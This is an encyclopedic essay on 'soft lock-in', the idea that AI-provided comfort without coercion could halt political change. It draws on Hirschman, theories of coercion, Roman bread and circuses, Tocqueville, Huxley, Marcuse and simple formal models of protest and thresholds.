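# Soft lock-in: whether comfort without coercion could end political change in AI-governed societies

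## What would it mean for comfort to lock a society in?

Soft lock-in is a hypothetical condition in which a society stops changing, permanently or for a very long time, without anyone forcing it to. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss it as one form of lock-in, the possibility that some event will settle how a society turns out for centuries or longer. Much of that discussion concerns dictators, or laws that AI systems enforce. Soft lock-in would instead come from comfort, with AI systems providing for people so well that few of them protest, leave or ask for anything different. In time, people may also lose the means to ask.

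A hypothetical country of thirty million people illustrates the idea. AI systems do most of its administration, production and advising, although humans hold all the offices. Everyone has a good flat, prompt medical care, a patient tutor for their children and more films and games than they could ever get through. Elections are held every four years, and observers find nothing wrong with the count. The borders are open and the press is free. But turnout has fallen from 70 percent to 20 percent, the parties disagree mainly about public holidays, and the last strike was before most voters were born. Parliament still has the legal power to take the budget back from the AI systems that prepare it, but no member has proposed this in forty years, and probably none could now write a budget.

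Whether this country is locked in depends partly on what "locked in" means and partly on what would happen if people tried to change the country, which nobody there has found out.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, define lock-in as a point before which there is notable uncertainty about how a feature of society will turn out in the long run, and after which that uncertainty is much smaller, with only a few of the earlier possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years. They mostly leave aside how likely this is. They also allow that stability might take little deliberate effort. Soft lock-in requires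 this to be true, because nobody in the comfortable country set out to stop political change.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of but still finds the term awkward, because it suggests a state that people cannot escape. Those in power might shape society in a certain way indefinitely because they never change their minds, even though they could at any time. MacAskill regards such cases as central, and a definition that requires escape to be impossible excludes them. Defining lock-in as mere persistence also works badly. A loose test of persistence includes too much, while a strict one excludes both a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust and events that decide much about the future without making any feature of society permanent. For example, whether the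 United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence arrives might matter for the very long run, even if the winner's system of government keeps changing.

The definition by Finnveden and his co-authors handles all of this, but it makes lock-in a large amount of predictable path-dependence with no sharp boundary, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect has it when history could easily have gone otherwise, when the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and when it predictably changes how good we should expect the far future to be.

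The people who could change course but never will matter most for soft lock-in. MacAskill has the powerful in mind, who have a motive to keep things as they are. A comfortable population has no comparable motive. It only lacks a reason to seek change, and reasons can arise later. If thirty million people go centuries without changing course, that needs an explanation, which it would not if only their rulers were resisting change.

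### Four conditions

A working definition for the comfortable case can use four conditions, which have to hold together:

1. Provision is high. Nearly everyone receives goods, services, care and entertainment that they find good, whether from the state, from companies or from AI systems.
2. There is no overt repression. Nobody punishes people, or threatens to, for criticising, organising or leaving.
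3. Voice and exit are falling. Fewer and fewer people try to change institutions from within, or leave them for others.
4. The ability to restart change is falling. If people did come to want something different, their chance of getting it would be lower than it used to be.

For comfort to lock a society in, it must also be the reason people don't challenge the political order. MacAskill describes a dictatorship after AGI whose population sincerely endorses the ruler because someone designed them to. Such a ruler would not need surveillance, since no one would ever rebel. This would be lock-in without repression, but the citizens' loyalty would come from their design rather than their comfort, even if they lived very well.

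The economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced the terms "voice" and "exit" in a 1970 book about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. A customer who changes banks uses exit, and one who complains to the manager uses voice. The same customer can do both. According to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short summary of the book, being unable to do either is a sign of oppression. People in the comfortable country are able to use both but don't.

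This silence may not mean that people are satisfied. Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a follow-up paper that shares the book's title, points out that once a government adopts a policy, everyone can enjoy it, including those who did nothing to bring it about. Each person is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. People who seem apathetic often care considerably but expect someone else to make the effort. A country could be full of people who want reform and are waiting for each other to act.

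Exit can mislead in the opposite direction. Hirschman describes dissatisfied customers who move back and forth between equally unsatisfactory suppliers. Each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none of them learns that anything is wrong. People in the comfortable country might change their AI provider every month, and the market would look lively in the statistics, with no effect on how any provider behaves. For the third condition, then, exit counts only if it leaves a provider worse off.

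Political quiet can also end with little warning. Hirschman first assumed that people try to avoid voice because it takes time and trouble. The wave of protest in the United States after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 changed his mind. He came to think that at such moments people seek out political action for its own sake, and that striving for a policy becomes the next best thing to having it. In his view, the taste for public action is much less stable than a preference for apples over pears. If he is right, forty years of low turnout are weak evidence about turnout in the forty-first, which is the main reason for including the fourth condition.

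Let *p* be the chance that a society changes fundamentally in a given year, if it has not done so already. Then *p* = *a* × *s*, where *a* is the chance that enough people try to change it and *s* is the chance that they succeed if they try. The chance of no change over a long period is the product of the chances of no change in each year. If *p* stays at 1 percent, the society has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a century unchanged and less than a 1 percent chance of getting through five. If *p* instead starts at 1 percent and falls steadily, halving every 25 years, the chance that the society never changes is about 69 percent.

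So a low but steady level of unrest allows slow change but rules out permanent lock-in, which would require something to keep pushing *a* or *s* towards zero. MacAskill describes people who could change course but won't, which is the case where *s* stays high and *a* falls to zero. That is possible in principle, but Hirschman observed that participation can break out suddenly. It is therefore hard to see what would hold *a* at zero for centuries unless people had also lost some of what they need in order to try, such as organisations, practical knowledge of how to run things, or any picture of an alternative. These losses belong under the fourth condition, as does any bargaining power people lose when AI systems do the work they used to do.

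### Where it sits among dystopias

In *The precipice* (2020), a book on risks to humanity's long-term potential, the philosopher Toby Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. He distinguishes three kinds by who wants that world, and *What is lock-in*, an essay from the organisation Formation Research, quotes his wording. In an undesired dystopia, people do not want their world, but society is built so that they can almost never act together to change it. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants it and imposes it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, people want their world but are mistaken, because it "falls far short of what they could have achieved."

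The EA Forum entry on dystopia gives an example of each kind. The enforced example is Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The undesired example is a toy case from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who refuses. Every citizen hates the rule but has good reason to obey it. The desired example is a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people hand over so much to AI agents or digital copies of minds that eventually nothing conscious is left, however much the inhabitants insist that their lives are going well.

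Soft lock-in involves no repression, so it can't be the enforced kind. It would most naturally begin as the desired kind, with people who like what they have, but it could later become undesired. A later generation might grow tired of the arrangement and find no unions, no working parties and no officials who can do without the AI systems. Their society, if it is a dystopia, would then be an undesired one, even though nobody enforced it. The change might be invisible from outside, because turnout would be just as low when people are content as when each is waiting for someone else to act.

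Ord's labels, unlike the four conditions, assume that the society has little value. How bad a world has to be to count as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. According to the EA Forum entry, for a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, even a world where everyone lives like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might qualify if it were permanent, because so much more was attainable. The definition leaves open whether contentment makes lock-in acceptable.

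### A contented democracy and a monastery

A rich democracy might have citizens who are mostly satisfied, rarely strike and have kept the same constitution for generations. The Formation Research essay defines lock-in as a feature's staying stable for a long time within reasonable error bounds. By that definition the Great Wall of China is locked in, and so is the constitution, which seems wrong, or at least unhelpful. Finnveden and his co-authors ask instead whether other outcomes still have a real chance, and in this democracy they do. Voters remove governments, courts overturn laws, and a new party can win seats within a few years of its founding. The country may be as quiet as the imagined one, but it does not meet the fourth condition. Hirschman thought that a healthy polity might swing between periods of intense participation and periods of very little, so a decade of low participation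 is not by itself a sign of lock-in.

The fourth condition is hard to check because it concerns what would happen if people tried to change course, and people in quiet societies rarely try. Two countries could have the same levels of turnout, protest and emigration, yet in one a determined majority would get its way within a year, while in the other it would find that no one can operate the tax system by hand. Legal powers are only limited evidence that change is possible, since the parliament in the imagined country has every power it needs on paper.

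A monastery raises a different problem, because its members are free to leave but would find it hard after forty years inside. It provides food, shelter and purpose for life, and its members seldom dispute its rule or leave. Hirschman admitted in his 1974 paper that he had too readily assumed that exit was costless. His example was a firm that has spent time and money training a specialised supplier and would have to spend both again to train another. Similarly, a monk who left at seventy would have to build a new life elsewhere.

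Even so, the monastery is a poor model of a society's lock-in. Its members chose it as adults who knew other ways to live, and the town outside keeps changing whatever the monks do. If every place people could move to had the same rules, and children grew up knowing nothing else, being free to leave would matter much less. Open borders are therefore good evidence against lock-in only where people have somewhere different to go.

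### Offers, threats and the critic's benefits

A state that quietly withdraws benefits from its critics, without imprisoning anyone, is a harder case than either of these. A woman organises a petition against the way AI systems allocate housing, and some months later her flat is smaller and her clinic appointments take longer to arrive. She still lives better than most people in history. Whether the second condition holds depends on whether the state has punished her or merely become less generous.

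Philosophers approach such cases through Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, A coerces B when A wants to keep B from doing something, credibly communicates that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and B holds back partly to avoid that consequence. Ordinary offers have the same structure. A robber will hurt you if you keep your money, and a salesman will withhold a holiday if you keep yours. The difference depends on a baseline, the situation you would have been in without the proposal. Refusing the robber leaves you worse off than that baseline because people normally keep both their money and their health, but refusing the salesman doesn't, because people don't normally receive free holidays.

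Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* distinguishes a statistical baseline, which is what one would normally expect to happen, from a moral baseline, which is what morality requires to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline but a threat relative to the moral one. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which for the slave is plainly the moral one.

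In the petitioner's case, everyone expects in the first year of the policy to keep their flat whatever they say. The state is therefore threatening its critics by the statistical baseline, and by the moral baseline too if people have a right to the flat. After thirty years of the same policy, everyone knows that critics live in smaller flats. A large flat in return for silence has become the normal course of events, so by the statistical baseline it is now an offer. This makes the statistical baseline useless for detecting lock-in, because the longer a penalty lasts, the less it looks like one. The moral baseline does not shift in the same way, but it requires a view about what people are owed. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard moralised account, says that a proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which he often understands as a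 violation of their rights. (For coercion he also requires that the recipient have no reasonable choice but to give in.) In a country where AI systems produce nearly everything, people may disagree about whether the flat is a right or a gift.

Quiet penalties are harder to classify as coercion. Nozick's conditions require that the state communicate its threat and that the threat succeed. If the petitioner never learns why she was given a smaller flat, or learns and carries on regardless, the state has not coerced her on his account. Her neighbours' behaviour matters more here. If they have noticed the pattern and stay quiet because of it, the threat has reached them, even if no official ever stated it. If nobody has noticed, fear of losing benefits cannot be what keeps them quiet, though secret cuts might still work by leaving critics too poor or too busy to organise. Scott Anderson, who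 ties coercion to the use of power to constrain or disable people, could count that as coercion. It seems best to follow his approach and treat any deliberate penalty for dissent as overt repression, even if no one announces it. A state that trims its critics' benefits would then fail the second condition.

Joel Feinberg measured coercion by the pressure a person feels, so on his account a sufficiently tempting offer can coerce. Very generous provision might then look like repression by itself, which would leave no soft form of lock-in to define. This objection doesn't apply to the purest case of soft lock-in, because nobody makes an offer whose pressure could be measured. Supporters and critics alike receive the flat, the clinic and the tutor unconditionally.

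An arrangement can be harmful even when nobody has been threatened. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island whose only prospective employer offers a pittance and also stops anyone from building boats. He called the offer coercive because the employer keeps the worker from something better. Joan McGregor focused instead on bargaining power. In her view, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one that depends on it if it can also influence whether the weaker one suffers some serious harm, and it does coerce if it takes advantage of this power. A universal provider already has this power even if it has never threatened anyone, so a comfortable country could quickly become coercive without building anything new.

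### Two separate claims

The worry about soft lock-in combines two claims. The first is that comfort makes people less likely to protest, organise or leave, even without threats. The second is that this quiet eventually becomes irreversible. Evidence for one claim can be worthless for the other. If people who receive generous payments protest less often than people who don't, that supports the first claim, but they might start protesting again a month after the payments stopped. A society can also lose the ability to change while its people are miserable and still protesting.

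The claim that comfort could permanently end political change needs a mechanism by which quiet now makes quiet later more likely. MacAskill describes one for rulers and calls it lock-in escape velocity. A government secures its position for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses the twenty to secure forty, so the point of no return may come long before any government could guarantee permanent rule from the outset. Comfort might work similarly without anyone planning it, if unions dissolve during a calm decade and their absence makes the next decade calmer. This is so far only a possibility, and every long political calm that ended in a few weeks of protest is evidence against it.

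## Did bread and circuses keep Rome quiet, and who made a theory of it?

Ancient Rome is the best-known historical case for the idea that comfort ends politics. Its emperors supposedly kept the people quiet with free bread and chariot races. The phrase "bread and circuses" comes from the poet Juvenal, writing in the early second century AD, about 150 years after emperors replaced the Roman Republic.

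Juvenal's *Satire 10* mocks the things people pray for, including power. His example is Sejanus, who ran Rome for the emperor Tiberius and was executed in AD 31. The crowd cheers as Sejanus's statues are melted down into frying pans. Juvenal says the same crowd would have hailed Sejanus as emperor within the hour if Tiberius had fallen instead. He adds that the people who once handed out consulships and legions now long for only two things, bread and circus games.

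The historian Devereaux (2024) points out in *Collections* that the Romans in Juvenal's poem lose their votes first. With no votes left to sell, they stop caring about public affairs, and only then do they want nothing except food and races. Some thirty lines later, Juvenal mentions a man who brought the citizens under his whip, meaning Caesar or Augustus. On this reading, the people lost their power by force and were left hoping only for bread and races. People now use the phrase to mean that rulers buy off their subjects, which Juvenal does not say.

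Historians also disagree about whom Juvenal blames. Devereaux reads the passage as rebuking the Roman people for abandoning their duty. Hillner (2014) thinks Juvenal was scolding his fellow elite men, half in jest, for letting an oligarchy turn into a monarchy. The Latin partly supports her, because Juvenal writes "we" in the line about selling votes, but he begins the passage by asking how the mob behaves. Either way, the passage is a satirist's complaint about people who had lost power generations earlier, so it is poor evidence of how they lost it.

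A few decades later Fronto, who taught the future emperor Marcus Aurelius, stated the modern version much more directly. He praised an earlier emperor for knowing that the grain distributions and the shows, above all else, hold the Roman people. His praise suggests that at least one man close to the palace believed in pacification, but not that it worked.

### What the Romans received

The grain dole began under the Republic. In 123 BC the tribune Gaius Gracchus passed a law that let citizens buy five modii of grain a month, about 33 kilograms, at a low fixed price. Another popular politician, Clodius, made the grain free in 58 BC, and the number of recipients reached about 320,000. Julius Caesar cut it to 150,000. Augustus, the first emperor, settled on about 200,000, in a city of nearly a million people. Recipients were adult male citizens, who qualified by status rather than need. Caesar's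 cut counts against the view that the Romans sold their republic for bread, because he did more than anyone else to destroy the republic while halving the number of people who received grain.

The ration fell far short of a comfortable living. Devereaux estimates that a household needed 100 to 200 modii of grain a year and that the dole supplied 60, or between 30 and 60 percent. The grain came unmilled, and nothing else was included until the third century. A family on the dole still needed wages, mostly from irregular day labour. He estimates that about 80 percent of the city's grain came through the market, and that the dole cost the treasury around 60 million sesterces a year, compared with well over 400 million for the army. He describes the dole as a way of steadying prices, which discouraged hoarding and prevented most bread riots.

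In Augustus's time, the games also took up less of an ordinary Roman's life than their reputation suggests. The calendar had 77 days of regular public games, of which 56 were for the theatre and 17 for the circus. Gladiators mostly appeared at other events. The Circus Maximus held perhaps 150,000 spectators, and the city's three theatres together held at most 28,000. Even if every seat was full every day, that makes about four million places a year, or roughly four per inhabitant. This estimate leaves out the extra shows that emperors put on, and the calendar had grown to 177 days by AD 354.

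Much of the grain came from Egypt and North Africa, partly as tax, so farmers there bore part of the burden of keeping the capital quiet. The state and individual officials shared the cost of the games. Tacitus reports in *The Annals* that in AD 14 the tribunes offered to pay for new games in honour of the dead Augustus, but the treasury paid instead. Officials evidently expected to gain from funding games themselves.

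*Bread and Circuses*, a 1976 book by the French historian Paul Veyne, is about what the givers hoped to gain. Elster (1993), in *A Historian and the Irrational*, describes it as a history of euergetism, the patronage that notables, senators and emperors practised in antiquity. Veyne argued that the rich gave because they enjoyed giving and because it displayed their superiority, not to take politics away from the people.

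Later historians mostly reject this. According to *Benefaction and rewards in the ancient Greek city* (2022), a review of a book by Marc Domingo Gygax, they now see an exchange in which benefactors gave buildings and festivals and expected crowns, statues and seats of honour for them. Domingo Gygax argues that cities sometimes awarded the honour first, which left the recipient little choice but to give. His evidence comes from Greek cities with rich private donors, so it applies to Roman emperors only loosely. But if emperors also wanted something in return, such as applause and public loyalty, the crowd had a little leverage because it could withhold them.

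### Riots, petitions and the Nika revolt

The crowd did withhold them, especially when food ran short. Suetonius says in *The Life of Claudius* that during a drought a mob stopped the emperor in the middle of the Forum and pelted him with abuse and pieces of bread, and he barely escaped into the palace by a back door. Claudius then did everything he could to bring in grain, even in winter, when sailing was dangerous. He promised to cover merchants' losses from storms and offered bounties to anyone who built ships. In *The Life of Nero*, Suetonius reports that people hated Nero more because he profited from high grain prices. While they went hungry, a ship was said to have arrived from Alexandria carrying sand for the court wrestlers. Someone tied a sack with an insulting message around the neck of one of Nero's statues.

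The dole may even have made such anger more political. It could keep people quiet while it lasted, but once an emperor took personal charge of the food supply, hungry people could blame him for a bad harvest. Tiberius told the Senate in AD 22 that neglecting the supply would ruin the state.

At the games, tens of thousands of people sat together, often with the emperor in view, and used the occasion to ask for things. When Tiberius moved a favourite public statue into his bedroom, the theatre crowd shouted until he put it back. In AD 32, complaints in the theatre about the price of grain went on for several days. In AD 41, spectators in the circus begged Caligula to lower taxes, and he had soldiers seize and kill those shouting. In AD 190, during a grain shortage, a protest that began at the races ended with the emperor Commodus giving up his powerful minister Cleander, whose head the crowd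 carried through the city.

In Hirschman's terms this is voice, and the circus was one of the few places where ordinary Romans still had any. But they asked for cheaper grain, lower taxes, a statue or a minister's dismissal, and there is little sign that they used the shows to demand their elections back. By petitioning the emperor, they also accepted that the decision was his. So although the games plainly didn't prevent protest, they may have limited it.

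The most violent example comes from Constantinople, the eastern capital, which had its own bread dole and racecourse, the Hippodrome. Its racing fans belonged to rival factions, the Blues and the Greens, who often fought each other. In January 532 the authorities botched the hanging of several rioters, and one man from each faction survived and took refuge in a church. At the next races the factions asked the emperor Justinian to pardon them. He refused, and the two sides united under the racing cheer "Nika", meaning "win". Over the following days they burned much of the city centre, made Justinian dismiss three unpopular officials, and crowned a rival emperor, Hypatius, in the Hippodrome. Justinian considered fleeing, but his generals trapped the crowd inside and killed about 30,000 people, according to the contemporary historian Procopius.

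Bread and races had not kept these people quiet, and the factions that the races created gave them a ready-made organisation for revolt. Justinian survived because soldiers put the revolt down. Yet even at its height, the revolt aimed to replace the emperor, not to abolish his office.

### How the assemblies lost their power

The evidence so far concerns protest against emperors. Tacitus gives the best support for the theory that comfort also helped them take power. He writes that Augustus "won over the soldiers with gifts, the populace with cheap corn", and everyone with the pleasures of peace. But in the next sentence he says that nobody opposed Augustus because the boldest men had died in battle or in the proscriptions, the official lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. The surviving nobles, he adds, gained wealth and promotion by obeying. In his account, cheap grain worked alongside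 an army, a purge and patronage.

Devereaux gives the peace most of the credit. Civil wars ran, with pauses, from 91 to 31 BC. He once estimated that Italy supplied around 170,000 soldiers a year over that period, though he now calls that figure sloppy and somewhat too high. By the end, almost nobody alive could remember the Republic working well. He concludes that the Romans gave up their votes to stop the killing. Relief from war is a kind of comfort too, but a very different one from a pleasant life with nothing to complain about.

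In AD 14 Tiberius transferred what remained of the elections from the people to the Senate, and Tacitus reports no complaint beyond idle talk. This is weak evidence that a contented public gave up its rights, because the emperor had already been choosing the most important magistrates and voters were losing very little by then. Tiberius's power also rested on soldiers as well as grain. Soldiers escorted him to the Forum and into the Senate House, and the first men to swear loyalty to him after the consuls were the commander of the guard and the superintendent of the grain supply.

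A better test came in AD 41, after members of the guard murdered Caligula. The consuls and the Senate occupied the Forum and meant to restore public liberty. According to *The Life of Claudius*, the populace stood around the senators' hall and called for a single ruler, naming Claudius. He then let the assembled soldiers swear allegiance and promised each of them a large sum of money. The people may have passed up this chance to end one-man rule because they were content, or because "liberty" meant rule by the Senate, whose rivalries had produced the civil wars, and the poor expected better treatment from an emperor. It is also unknown whether the soldiers would have accepted a return to Senate rule.

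Rome is therefore a weak example of soft lock-in. Rule by emperors lasted, in the East until 1453, but provision was modest and repression was open. Tacitus writes that by the death of Augustus few people were left who had seen the Republic. This lack of experience with an alternative could outlast any particular ruler, but it came from the passing of two generations and would have happened whether the dole was generous or not.

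### La Boétie and Tocqueville

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie turned the Roman example into a theory. He wrote his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1550, when he was about twenty, and it came out after his death. He wanted to know why millions of people obey one man who has only two hands and two eyes. He argued that a tyrant's strength comes entirely from his subjects, so they can bring him down without fighting if they stop serving him.

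Part of La Boétie's answer is games. He calls the plays, gladiators and strange beasts of antiquity a bait for servitude. He retells a story about Cyrus of Persia, who put down a revolt in the Lydian city of Sardis and, instead of leaving a garrison, opened taverns, brothels and public games. Roman emperors feasted the crowd, which thanked them without noticing that it was getting back a fraction of its own property. La Boétie ranks habit above bait as a cause, because people who grow up in servitude do not miss a freedom they never had. But he thinks the real secret of tyranny is a chain of profit. Five or six men share the tyrant's gains, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those, until a large part of the country has a stake in the tyranny.

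If bait caused the quiet, the people who received the most of it should have been the most docile, but the crowds of Rome and Constantinople were among the most troublesome in the empire. The comparison is not quite fair, because these crowds were also the largest and the closest to the palace. La Boétie's remedy, to stop serving, also has a gap. Anyone who stops alone will probably suffer for it, and Hirschman's point about people waiting for each other to act applies here too. Nor does La Boétie explain why comfort should make obedience permanent. In his account, people could always end it at once if they all wanted to.

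Alexis de Tocqueville came much closer to such a reason. He was a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, and in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840) he described a kind of despotism for which he could find no existing name. Later writers call it soft despotism. He thought it develops out of equality. When the old ranks disappear, so do the lords, guilds and local bodies that stood between a person and the state, which leaves people roughly equal but individually weak. They withdraw into a small circle of family and friends, busy themselves with their own comforts, and begin to see public business as a distraction from real life.

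Somebody still has to do that business, and the central government is willing to do it. Tocqueville imagines an immense, mild power that looks after people as a parent would, but aims to keep them in childhood. It provides for their needs, arranges their pleasures and settles their inheritances. It covers society with small, complicated rules. It seldom forces people to act but constantly keeps them from acting. Each decision they hand over is minor, but over time they lose the practice of making decisions, especially together.

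Tocqueville argued that the more a government does in place of voluntary associations, the less people know how to form them, and the more they need the government. Elections do not break this loop, because people who have stopped managing their own affairs are poorly prepared to choose those who will manage them. They stop being dependent just long enough to choose a master, then become dependent again. He still thought this far better than giving the same powers to someone nobody could vote out.

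La Boétie explains only why people might not try to change their society. Tocqueville describes the kind of mechanism that soft lock-in needs, because he also explains why people might become less likely to succeed if they did try. Comfortable people see less reason to organise, and people who have not organised for a generation are worse at it when a reason appears.

Tocqueville's claim is also testable. If he was right, people should form fewer associations as the state takes over more of their tasks, and they should find it harder to start forming them again afterwards. A country where state provision and associations grew together for decades would count heavily against him, which is one reason modern welfare states matter to the argument. He also later argued that improving conditions can make people more rebellious, which is another difficulty for the claim. He never claimed that the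 slide was inevitable, since he treated associations, local self-government and a free press as remedies.

### Huxley and Marcuse

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) is probably the most famous picture of a society that nobody wants to leave. In a 1946 foreword, he wrote that the rulers of an efficient totalitarian state would control slaves who "do not have to be coerced, because they love their servitude." The novel's World State supplies sex, sport, films that viewers can feel, and a drug called soma that removes unhappiness without a hangover.

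In the novel, though, comfort does surprisingly little to keep people quiet. The state grows embryos in bottles, stunts most of them to fit their caste, and plays lessons to sleeping children until each caste likes its own position. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, describes two experiments that dispensed with part of this system. On Cyprus the Controllers settled 22,000 members of the top caste, with good land and equipment, and let them run the island themselves. Within six years they had a civil war, which killed 19,000 of them. In Ireland the state cut the working day to four hours, which led to unrest and a large rise in soma use. So Huxley's own character says that abundance and leisure are not enough, and that people must also be made to fit their place.

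The World State also uses gentle force. When a visitor from outside throws away a hospital's soma ration, police calm the riot that follows with soma vapour and a soothing recording, and the Controllers exile misfits to islands. This makes the World State closer to MacAskill's dictatorship, with its designed loyalty, than to soft lock-in. Evidence against Huxley would have to show that conditioning fails or wears off, for instance that intensively conditioned children still come to want other things as adults. A novel cannot settle whether conditioning lasts. *Dystopia and Political Imagination in the Twentieth Century* (Cole, 2017), a dissertation in political theory, treats Huxley's and Orwell's books as thought experiments about where society might go, which seems right.

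Cole also traces the mid-century debate about mass society back to Tocqueville. The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse joined that debate, fearing that prosperity and technical progress could hide domination from the citizens of capitalist democracies. Unlike Huxley, he was describing the present, and his *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) opens with the claim that a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom" prevails in advanced industrial civilisation.

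Marcuse's explanation is that an industrial society produces the goods people want and also, through advertising, the media and work itself, makes people want them. He calls many of these needs false, meaning that particular social interests impose them on people and that satisfying them keeps toil and injustice going. A worker and his boss may watch the same television programme and visit the same resorts. Marcuse takes this as a sign of how far the worker has come to share the needs that keep the system running, not as evidence that class has disappeared. Unions that once opposed the system now bargain for a bigger share of its products, and radical ideas sound unrealistic because the existing order keeps supplying what people want.

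Marcuse's theory is hard to prove wrong. He can reply that the system produced people's satisfaction if they say they are satisfied, and that it will absorb their protest if they object. He saw part of this problem, and wrote that individuals must ultimately judge for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free to give their own answer. He offered no clear test of when they are free.

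His claim about political quiet is easier to test. Four years after the book appeared, students across the rich world revolted, some of them readers of Marcuse, and in France millions of workers went on strike in May 1968. This counts against the strong claim that affluence had already closed off opposition, but less against a weaker version, since the French government won a large majority in the election that June. Marcuse had warned in his introduction that he would waver between the hypothesis that advanced industrial society could contain fundamental change for the foreseeable future and the hypothesis that forces existed which could break through.

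## How could comfort reduce protest and exit when no one is threatened?

Tocqueville and Marcuse described what comfort does to whole societies. Neither worked out how comfortable a person has to be before she stops asking for change, or whether that threshold rises as her society gets richer. Researchers can answer such questions with small formal models. These models are crude, but their assumptions are easy to see, and the results depend heavily on one or two of them.

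### The price of acceptance

Suppose someone receives provision worth *T*. She can accept it or join an attempt to change her country's institutions. If the attempt succeeds she will have *V*, and if it fails she will fall back on *L*. She puts the chance of success at *p* (the earlier formula for yearly change used *s* for this chance). She accepts if her provision is worth at least as much to her as the gamble:

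*u*(*T*) ≥ *p* × *u*(*V*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*L*)

Here *u* is utility, a measure of how much she values what she has. If her utility is logarithmic, every doubling adds the same satisfaction, so going from 10 to 20 pleases her as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The least she will accept is then *V*ᵖ × *L*¹⁻ᵖ. A risk-neutral person, who values every extra unit equally, needs *pV* + (1 − *p*)*L*. With *p* = 0.3, the lowest acceptable provision comes out as follows:

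| | *V* = 100, *L* = 10 | *V* = 1,000, *L* = 10 | *V* = 1,000, *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 20 (20% of *V*) | 40 (4% of *V*) | 200 (20% of *V*) |
| Risk-neutral | 37 (37% of *V*) | 307 (31% of *V*) | 370 (37% of *V*) |

Abundance alone does not reduce the share of a possible gain that a person would accept to stay quiet. In the first two columns, what she could win grows tenfold, but a person with logarithmic utility settles for only twice as much as before, so her share falls from 20 percent to 4. This fall depends on assuming that *L* stays at 10, so that failure remains as painful as before while the rest of society grows rich. If people whose reforms fail also live ten times better, she again wants 20 percent. For a risk-neutral person, the share falls only slightly even when *L* stays at 10.

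Economists who study civil war ran into the same problem. Poor countries have more civil wars, and a common explanation is that poor people give up little by fighting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic shocks and civil war*, showed in a formal model that this does not explain the pattern. *Mutual Fears and Civil War* explains that as income rises, fighters give up more, but the winner also takes more. Holtermann, in *Explaining the Development–Civil War Relationship*, argues that the weak reach of poor states matters more than how little people give up by joining a rebellion.

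Wars tend to follow sudden losses of income, partly because a bad year reduces what people give up by fighting now more than it reduces what they could win permanently. Satyanath, Miguel and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used variation in rainfall to isolate the effect of growth in 41 African countries. A five-percentage-point drop in growth increased the likelihood of conflict the following year by half. Civil war is very different from low turnout in a rich country, but these findings suggest that avoiding sudden drops in provision may matter more for political quiet than keeping provision high.

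In the acceptance model, a failed reformer in a country without repression keeps her flat, her clinic and her tutor, so *L* equals *T*. The condition for acceptance then reduces to *T* ≥ *V*, which means she should try for any change that would leave her better off. If she doesn't try, something other than the threat of punishment must be holding her back.

One possible explanation is that comfort makes the gains from reform too small to justify the effort. If the time and trouble of trying would lower her utility by *c*, she tries only when *p* × [*u*(*V*) − *u*(*T*)] exceeds *c*. With logarithmic utility and *p* = 0.3, trying for a reform that would give her 50 more is worth about 0.21 to her if she has 50 now, but only 0.015 if she has 1,000, so a rich person may reasonably not bother. However, a reform that would double what she has is worth the same to her at any level of wealth. Comfort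 should therefore weaken demands for a fixed sum much more than demands for a larger share, and it need not weaken demands for things that provision can't replace, such as a say in how the country is run.

She might also fear that a failed attempt would disrupt the services she relies on. For example, parliament might take the budget back from the AI systems and mismanage it, so that the clinics close for a month. *L* would then be below *T*, even though nobody had threatened anyone. If her provision is 100 and a reform would raise it to 150, she stops trying once failure would reduce it by about 16 percent. This fear seems the most plausible way for comfort to keep people quiet without threats, and it grows stronger as they depend more on systems they could not run themselves.

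In a country of thirty million, her own choice hardly affects whether the attempt happens, although the discussion so far has treated it as decisive. What she does will depend much more on what she sees other people doing.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this dependence in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must join a riot before she will. At that point, the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for her. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone.

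Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1, then the person at 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person at 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

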